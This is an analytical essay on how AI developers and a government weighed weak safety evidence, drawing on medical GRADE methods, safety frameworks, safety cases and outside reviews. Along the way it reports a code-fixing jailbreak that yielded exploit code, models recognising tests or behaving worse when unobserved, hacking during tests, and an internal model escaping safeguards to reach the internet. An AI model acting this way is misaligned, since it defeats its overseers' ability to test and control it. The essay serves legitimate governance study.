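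| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 10% | 36% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 50% | 83% |

If the break-even probability for releasing the model is 2%, the undercutting finding changes the decision only in the middle row. A developer who began at 1% would release the model with or without the finding, and one who began at 50% would withhold it either way. The estimate also moves less when other independent evidence remains. If the developer who began at 10% had a second result that was five times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, losing the first test would raise its estimate from 0.2% to only 2.2%.

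Nobody has measured how often AI models cause global catastrophes, so any estimate of that risk must combine a prior belief with indirect evidence. When some of that evidence is undercut, the prior belief counts for more. A medical panel often avoids this problem because its estimate comes directly from studies.

Losing reassurance can amount to having evidence of harm in two circumstances. One is when there are already independent grounds for expecting the harm, and the lost evidence was the main reason for discounting them. The contractor platforms come close to this. Anthropic already treats its most capable models as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon. Once it knew the filters had been off, it still had the evidence of that ability but much less reassurance to weigh against it. A panel could reasonably say that it had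 weak evidence of a possible catastrophe.

Some failures of safety evidence are themselves more likely if the system is dangerous. A wrongly configured filter is not evidence about a model's intentions, because staff could make that mistake with any model. But if testers find that a model behaves worse whenever it thinks nobody is watching, they lose trust in the test and gain a reason to fear the model. An ability to recognise tests falls somewhere between these cases, since a harmless but capable model might have it too.

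The hacking incidents include both kinds of finding. The attacks count against the models, while the months they went undetected count mainly against Anthropic's monitoring. The attacks are only weak evidence of catastrophic misalignment, because attacking a website during a hacking test is very different from secretly sabotaging safety research. But the catastrophic-harm exception was written for weak evidence, so a panel with good reason to think the benefits of the restricted use were modest could apply it here.

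People will still disagree about what counts as independent grounds for expecting harm. Mowshowitz believes that AI systems built by automated research will be misaligned by default, so he starts with a much higher estimate of the chance of harm than someone who regards misalignment as an unusual fault. For arguments this uncertain, Barrett and colleagues accept theoretical support in place of direct measurements of a system, but they want that support made explicit. A panel that relies on such an argument should state it and rate its certainty like any other evidence. Otherwise it may present a belief it already held as something the undercutting finding revealed.

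## When have AI decisions been firmer than their evidence?

In August 2026 Anthropic raised a risk rating but kept working much as before. In four other decisions in 2025 and 2026, a company or government department took a definite step based on evidence that was weak, disputed or secret. None of these decision makers used GRADE. As in the audits of medical guidelines, matching a choice to one of the five situations shows only that a good reason was available.

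### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels. At the baseline, ASL-2, it trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and guards against opportunistic theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. ASL-3 adds stronger defences against theft of the weights and against use of the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model needs ASL-3 if it can significantly help someone with basic technical training to obtain, produce or deploy such a weapon.

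When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it did not know whether the model could significantly help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some weapons-related proxy tasks. Some outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. In GRADE's terms, this evidence was indirect.

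Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 while saying it had not determined whether the model needed them. It wanted the protections running before a model required them, and it expected to spend time debugging them. It said it might return to ASL-2 if further tests put Opus 4 below the ASL-3 threshold.

The main new protection was a set of classifiers, AI models that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests, which burdens users, though vetted organisations could get exemptions. Anthropic paid for moderately more computing and for over 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that stealing the model's weights would take a long time.

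The closest GRADE situation is when panels advise pregnant women to avoid certain blood pressure drugs. The model is about equally useful with or without the filter to people who never ask about dangerous biology, but only the unfiltered version might help someone build a weapon. A virologist whose question is blocked loses something, so the catastrophic-harm exception fits her case better. Either way, the expectation that few people would be in her position came from Anthropic's own testing.

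The precaution may also have been less voluntary than it sounds. Anthropic summarises its policy as requiring the higher level unless the company has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. On that reading, failing to rule out the danger was enough to require ASL-3.

Anthropic was right that it would soon need the ASL-3 protections. By February 2026 it was applying them to Claude Opus 4.6 because of that model's demonstrated capabilities. This does not show that Opus 4 had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic also failed to apply its firm precaution everywhere, since the gap in the biological filters on contractors' platforms began the month Opus 4 came out.

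### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

ChatGPT agent was an OpenAI product that could search the web, operate a browser and run code. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model has High biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but it treated the launch as High and called the decision "a precautionary approach".

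The test results were mixed:

- On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models, although all of them beat the average human score of 40%.
- When asked to repair faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than earlier models but worse than the median scientist with a PhD.
- On ten hard questions that required searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5.
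- Seven experts spent three to five hours each with a version that had no safeguards. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes, but also that its errors could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

The gap between the two models in the third result would probably be smaller on the whole question set, because SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that ran the test, chose questions that o3 usually got wrong.

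During two of SecureBio's tests, the agent stopped doing long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. It then scored below o3. Those low scores are poor evidence of safety because the agent was apparently not working as designed.

OpenAI's main argument was that its previous models were already close to the threshold and each new one was slightly more capable. If a developer compares each release only with the last one, it may never see a change large enough to trigger stronger safeguards, even when the combined gains cross the threshold. This is a good reason not to wait for definitive evidence about a single release, but it does not show where the threshold is or whether this model had reached it.

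One OpenAI employee gave a reason closer to avoiding regret. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2025), he acknowledged that nobody could be sure the model would enable a novice, but thought that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". If the safeguards prove unnecessary, some people will have had harmless questions refused, whereas leaving them out could have led to an enormous and permanent loss if the danger was real.

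The decision therefore resembles the one about Opus 4, both in its GRADE situation and in its downsides. OpenAI had the agent refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and set up systems to send suspicious ones to experts for review. OpenAI could loosen these measures at any time. When it released GPT-5, it took the same precaution with one of the new models and said, in almost the same statement, that the evidence was still not definitive.

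### Sabotage reports, February 2026

As another precaution, Anthropic wrote a document setting out the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them. Its policy requires this once a model crosses a threshold called AI R&D-4, which means the model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company.

The company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but Anthropic's tests could no longer establish this because the model had roughly reached the scores below which the ability could easily be ruled out. Anthropic relied instead on general impressions of the model's work and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could do the whole job.

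A survey like that is weak evidence. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of staff, their unanimous answer would be compatible with up to about 17% of all staff disagreeing, because a sample of that size would still be unanimous about 5% of the time (0.83 to the power of 16). A larger survey would narrow that range, but it would still measure opinions about the model rather than its capabilities.

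In its policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls these assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage report for every clearly more capable frontier model, so that compliance would not depend on such judgments alone. It published the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February, a few days after releasing the model.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* puts the risk at "very low but not negligible". It argues that:

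1. Anthropic's training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
2. Tests found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. The model could probably not have hidden them from those tests.
4. It has too little ability to reason in secret or carry out long plans to do great harm while Anthropic monitors it.

Some of the supporting evidence is weak. To check whether training rewarded the pursuit of power, Anthropic had Opus 4.5 score its training environments from 0 to 100 for that risk. No environment it scored got more than 18, but this result is only as reliable as Opus 4.5's judgment. Anthropic also admits that its case is weaker at ruling out a model that behaves dangerously only in certain situations.

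Anthropic gave an unredacted copy to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In its March review, METR agreed with the rating but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was also more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR accepted the conclusion and separately marked down the evidence for it, which is close to what a GRADE panel does.

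It also means some of METR's confidence came from evidence that did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. The report fits none of the five situations, because it did not restrict or recommend anything. It took staff time, and there was nothing to reverse. The release was the firmer decision, and it depended on the judgment that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold.

METR was more critical of Anthropic's separate February Risk Report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. A later discovery also weakened the sabotage report. That report relied partly on the absence of warning signs from earlier models, but in August Anthropic discovered the January hacking incident, which had happened before it published the report.

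### The Commerce Department's order, June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

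The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's case as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

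Some of the evidence for the order was strong. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled experts. Nobody disputed that the Amazon researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's filters. But the evidence that the bypass gave an attacker anything new was weak.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including Anthropic's much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 removed almost none of the danger Amazon described, since an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic ran these tests and had the most to gain from the result, but the government has published nothing that contradicts them.

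There was also evidence in favour of the safeguards. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to break them without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful help. A narrow bypass is evidence against the claim that the filters block everything, but Anthropic had never made that claim. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that they block the most dangerous uses.

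The case against Mythos 5 is harder to follow. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards by design and relies on restrictions on who can use it, so a hole in Fable 5's safeguards has little bearing on it. The government may have been worried about foreign partners, but it did not say so. It let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls on both models.

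#### What the government made public

The government did not publish the order, the reason for it or its legal basis, according to Just Security. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern and that, as of 12 June, officials had described their evidence only verbally.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he confirmed no other department had reviewed the decision and said no such review was required. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. By Anthropic's account, researchers there tested the safeguards in place before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The center's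 assessment is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it was more qualified than that summary.

Outsiders also don't know what would trigger another order. In June the president had ordered a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that officials reportedly finished it in early August. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear even which models it covers.

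#### Does it fit the catastrophic-harm exception?

The order fits only the wider version of the exception, because the government offered no evidence that the benefit was modest. Anthropic says it had deployed the product to hundreds of millions of people.

The best defence of the decision is that little would be lost if it proved wrong. Users lost the model for 18 days and could use others in the meantime, while a serious cyberattack could do far more damage. According to an official quoted by Axios, the administration had also tried a milder step first by asking Anthropic to pause the release, but the request failed (Transformer, *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*).

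That defence works only if withdrawal would have made an attack less likely. If other models offered attackers the same help, the order had almost no benefit, and even a small downside outweighed it. Officials also could not have promised on 12 June that regret would be low, because they had set no end date.

Some effects of the order outlasted its reversal. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the department lifted the controls after reviewing the security concerns. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests in routine programming. Anthropic had also committed to giving the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with computing power for testing them. Kessler told Congress that other companies now knew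 his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate.

After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate each jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to discover. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low for added capability. It might score higher for ease of use and discovery, because asking a model to fix code does not sound difficult. With a shared scale, the two sides would at least have seen that they were arguing about different things.

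### Claude Mythos Preview: a restriction with strong evidence

In April 2026, two months before the Commerce Department's order, Anthropic itself limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected users instead of releasing it to everyone. It did so because the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* reports that the model exposed tens of thousands of vulnerabilities.

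This evidence is much more direct than a biology quiz. When a model reports a flaw in a real program, its maintainers can check whether the flaw exists, whereas evaluators of biological risk can't let a novice try to build a weapon. Anthropic could therefore be highly certain that the model had the dangerous ability, but less certain about how many criminals would have used it and how much damage they would have done.

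A firm restriction needs no special exception when the evidence is that good, provided the likely harm clearly outweighs what people lose by waiting. Anthropic gave up sales, and people without access lost a useful model, including some software maintainers who could have used it to find flaws in their own code before attackers did. The restriction was easy to relax in stages. In June the public got Fable 5, which passes cybersecurity requests to an older and weaker model.

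### Who paid and who explained

| Decision | Evidence of danger | Who bore the cost | Reversibility | Public explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 | Weak, mostly proxy tasks | Anthropic and some users with harmless biology questions | Easy | Yes, including what would end it |
| High rating for ChatGPT agent | Weak and mixed | OpenAI and some users with harmless biology questions | Easy | Yes |
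| Sabotage reports | Little; the tests could no longer rule out the ability | Anthropic's staff | Nothing to reverse | Yes |
| Commerce Department's order | Strong on the model's ability, disputed on the bypass | Anthropic and every user of both models | Lifted after 18 days, with lasting side effects | Almost none |
| Limits on Claude Mythos Preview | Strong on the model's ability | Anthropic and everyone without access | Easy, in stages | Yes |

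In the first two cases, the precaution also allowed the company to keep selling its product. Anthropic has been open about this trade-off with Fable 5, which it launched with a very broad filter on biology questions and then refined. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months. Filters like these may well be the right choice, but calling them "precautionary" leaves out that the company, while cautious about the model's abilities, is confident that its safeguards will work. It should state how certain it is about both.

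The government's decision burdened the most people most heavily, with the least explanation. The lack of explanation matters partly because officials may have had other motives. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting, and the defense secretary publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. None of this proves bad faith, but without a published reason, nobody can separate officials' judgment of the risk from their view of the company.

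Officials could have explained the order without publishing details of the jailbreak, which might help attackers. They could have issued a note like this invented one: "We compared ending foreign access at once with leaving Fable 5 available while Anthropic repairs a fault. We have low certainty that the fault gives attackers help they could not get from other models. We are acting because the possible harm is catastrophic, and we will lift the order when an independent test shows that the repair works." Anthropic would also have known from the first day what it had to do to get its models back.

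## Do written safety policies keep the two judgments apart?

The Commerce Department withdrew two models without publishing any rules for doing so, but the largest AI developers do publish rules for their own decisions. A reader can check such a policy for how the developer must state its certainty, how it gets from the evidence to a decision, who decides, and what would make them reconsider.

### Anthropic's original rule

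Anthropic wrote the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy followed what Anthropic describes as an "if-then" principle, under which the company had to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still presented the policy as a public promise not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

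Until October 2024, Anthropic relied on tests chosen in advance. After that, it needed a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Without such a case, it had to apply the stronger safeguards, which is how weak evidence led to ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4.

A rule like this settles in advance what to do when certainty is low, so executives under commercial pressure don't have to argue the case again for each model. In GRADE's terms, it is a standing strong recommendation for safeguards whenever nobody can rule out the danger. But the rule treats a probably dangerous model the same as one that is merely hard to test, however burdensome the safeguards are.

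### Why Anthropic replaced it

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave three reasons for it.

The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

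Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the most capable models alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by making the higher levels easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

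The first reason is a weak ground for dropping the rule, because Anthropic says it took the precaution in the ambiguous cases and that the burden was reasonable. The ambiguity mainly weakened its case for action by governments and other companies. The last reason is more serious. If nobody can build the required safeguards, the rule becomes a commitment to stop, and Anthropic argues that stopping alone could leave the world less safe.

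In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The old promise therefore gave outsiders less assurance than many of them believed. Someone who wanted a binding promise could conclude that the policy needed outside enforcement, not fewer commitments.

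### Version 3.4: how Anthropic states its certainty

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers at least four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. For each, Anthropic must set out its evidence, its safeguards, how well they work, and the remaining risk.

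The policy does not require a certainty rating. It recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" for safety, but it does not define "strong". Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment.

The recommended standard of evidence rises with the danger. While sabotage by a misaligned model is only plausible, a developer may rely on a simple argument that the model lacks the ability to carry it out. Once AI systems can automate research, they may be producing much of the safety analysis, so a developer should examine whether they have manipulated the evidence. This explicitly directs developers to look for findings that undercut the safety analysis, but it is one of the recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow unilaterally.

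Anthropic's August 2026 report gives probabilities in words. Anthropic judges unknown severe and pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models and "unlikely" based on its alignment assessment. Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of how it trained the current models each lead it to "somewhat unlikely". It combines these four arguments to reach "very unlikely", which is reasonable only if one argument can fail without the others failing too.

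A separate part of the report lists limitations. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or their abilities may change suddenly as the models grow. The policy does not require Anthropic to say how far such doubts reduce its confidence. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objections in the report without changing its conclusions. A GRADE panel can also leave a rating unchanged after noting a flaw, but it has to explain why the flaw doesn't matter.

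### Version 3.4: how Anthropic decides

A Risk Report must also say whether the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. The policy lists this determination separately from the risk assessment, so it does distinguish the two judgments. But the determination has much less structure than an Evidence-to-Decision framework. Anthropic doesn't have to compare deployment with a restricted release or a delay, or say whose values it used to weigh benefits against harms.

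Anthropic must analyze benefits more fully only when it believes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk.

The firmest commitments now depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research:

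- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

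Under the old rule, doubt about Anthropic's own model was enough to trigger safeguards, but a delay under these commitments depends on good evidence about other companies, which often keep such information secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. In those cases, the policy allows a pause but does not require one.

### Version 3.4: who decides, and what reopens the decision

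Staff experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who implements the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment and development. They send the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The board and the trust must approve the report if the argument that the added risk is small plays a major role.

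The same two people therefore judge the evidence and make the decision. GRADE panels also do both, but a panel member with a conflict of interest may have to leave the discussion. A chief executive with a product to sell has an obvious conflict but cannot withdraw from the decision.

Between regular reports, Anthropic must publish a new analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of concluding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has analysed.

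Neither trigger covers an undercutting finding. If Anthropic learns that an old test was unreliable or that a filter was not running, the models may be no more capable than before. Anthropic generally reports such lapses in its next regular report. For example, the gap in the contractors' filters ended in April 2026, and the next Risk Report came out in August. A third trigger, for evidence that no longer supports a published rating, would cover these cases.

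### A threshold that Anthropic met on expectations

The threshold for automated AI research shows how the policy works under uncertainty. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second test requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the normal rate, and that automation plausibly explains much of the increase. If better algorithms and more computing normally produced a ninefold gain each year, twice that rate would mean two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

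In the public August report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

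An estimate that close to the threshold is weak evidence of which side the true value is on. If the 1.97 had a standard error of 0.2 (a figure invented for illustration), there would be about a 44% chance that the true factor was above two. The public wording gave the verdict without this uncertainty. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing's explanation that this was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is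 about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

Anthropic's determination triggers less than it would have under an if-then rule. Version 3.4 requires outside review of a Risk Report that covers a highly capable model and has redactions that prevent readers from judging its conclusions. Because the determination was about Anthropic's pace of progress rather than a specific model, it is unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable. The commitment for a company in the lead is broader because it also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop".

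Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic then took the firmer step of postponing the first stage of training its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will also wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, stressed that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. OpenAI had delayed training in September for a more specific reason, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained internet access.

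*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's measures as voluntary first steps towards the legislation Amodei wants, not as requirements of the company's policy. A fixed waiting period gives staff time to find problems, but reaching the end of it doesn't show that there are none. Readers would learn more from knowing which findings would lengthen the wait.

### Three other frameworks

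OpenAI's policy is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models. The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy with the 2025 editions of the other three documents, which may have changed since.

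| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | EU code (July 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement of certainty | In the reasoning of a Risk Report, with no scale | An internal advisory group says whether it is confident in the safeguards | A safety case argues that the risk is acceptable | The developer adds a safety margin to allow for uncertainty |
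| Route to a decision | The company explains whether benefits justify risks | High-capability models need sufficient safeguards before release | Models that reach a critical capability level need an adequate safety case before release | The developer proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria it set in advance |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, with advice from the group and oversight by a board committee | The company's governance bodies | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office |
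| What reopens the decision | A regular report, or a more capable or riskier model | A new frontier model, an unexpectedly capable update, or a change that makes earlier reports inapplicable | Meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance | Grounds to think the justification no longer holds, as well as regular updates |

OpenAI's framework separates two questions about evidence, with one report on what a model can do and another on whether the safeguards work. OpenAI could therefore treat ChatGPT agent as High capability on weak evidence and then judge the safeguards separately. But the advisory group's advice depends directly on its confidence in the safeguards. It can recommend release if it is confident, or otherwise ask for more evidence, stronger safeguards or a different kind of release.

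The EU code deals most directly with undercut evidence. A developer must update its report to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risk, even if the model hasn't changed. It must also say in advance which foreseeable conditions would defeat that justification. The contractors' missing filters would probably have required an update.

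Unlike a GRADE rating, the code's safety margin adjusts the limit for uncertainty by a stated amount. Suppose a developer considers a model too dangerous if it can complete 20% of a set of attack tasks, and thinks its tests may understate this ability by 5 percentage points. The developer would then set its limit at a score of 15%, and critics could dispute the 5 points separately from the 20%. But this method requires the developer to know roughly how wrong its tests might be, and after an undercutting finding it often no longer knows that.

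### How safety cases express confidence

A safety case usually supports one main claim, such as "deploying this system does not pose an unacceptable risk". Developers can rarely be certain of such a claim, so they need a way to express how confident they are.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby designed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging safety cases, around the view that no single number can express confidence. Assessors consider how well the evidence and argument support the claim, which doubts (called defeaters) people have raised, and which of them remain. For example, a finding that a model recognises its tests is a defeater that undercuts the claim in Pollock's sense. The developer must either resolve each defeater or record why it accepts the remaining risk.

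*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an argument that a model is not capable enough to help with cyberattacks. The researchers found it hard to quantify their confidence, but trying to do so revealed ways to improve the argument. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models act as an expert panel whose members compare reasons and revise their figures. Such a panel is easy to rerun, but its members may make the same mistakes.

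Numbers are hard to use partly because small doubts add up. Suppose a safety case depends on ten claims, all of which must be true, and assessors are 95% sure of each. If the claims fail independently, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%. If no two claims can fail together, the chance is only 50%. If they all fail together or not at all, it is 95%. So the assessors need to know how the claims depend on each other, as well as how likely each one is to be true.

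A 60% result would mean a 40% chance that the argument contains a false claim, not a 40% chance of disaster, because the system might still be safe for other reasons. An executive who confused the two could stop a harmless system, and one who forgot how doubts accumulate could read ten scores of 95% as near certainty. Barrett, Fox and colleagues also propose ways to report confidence to executives.

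Whether a safety case separates confidence from the decision depends largely on its main claim. "This model cannot break into a well-defended network" is a factual claim, so someone can judge how confident to be in it before deciding whether to deploy the model. "The risk is acceptable" already includes a judgment about how much risk to take. If confidence in the second claim falls, a reader can't tell whether the evidence has weakened or the company has become more cautious.

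The August 2026 paper by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues deliberately ties confidence to the decision. Under its "true enough" test, the same evidence can be adequate for a small internal trial but inadequate for a public release. The GRADE Working Group's definition of certainty depends on the decision in much the same way.

A safety case covers only part of what a GRADE panel considers. It is an argument that a system is safe enough, and it leaves out how much good the system does and who would be worse off if it were delayed. If the argument fails, the company still has to choose whether to restrict the system, delay it or look for better evidence.

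### Outside reviewers

In Version 3.4, Anthropic asks outside reviewers of a Risk Report to comment on whether the report contains enough information, how rigorous its analysis is, where they disagree with its claims, and how the company could reduce the risk. The first two questions concern the evidence and the third concerns the conclusions, so a reviewer can accept a conclusion and still reject the case for it.

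In its May 2026 review of the February Risk Report's section on automated research, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It thought the staff survey revealed little about the level of risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research.

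METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the August report using extensive private data. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, almost twelve weeks after the report. By then Anthropic had released a newer pair of models and was days from announcing another. Anthropic had not needed a review to go ahead, and according to Mowshowitz, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request one.

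Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the review's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. That helps readers judge how much they must take on trust, but they still cannot check the evidence themselves.

Reviewers who work inside a company could respond faster. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access, which should bring outsiders' understanding of the company's systems closer to its own. Six METR employees now have workspace and equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports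 that it cannot veto what they publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Narrow access can reduce certainty because an assessor who sees only part of a company's evidence may miss a flaw that undermines the rest.

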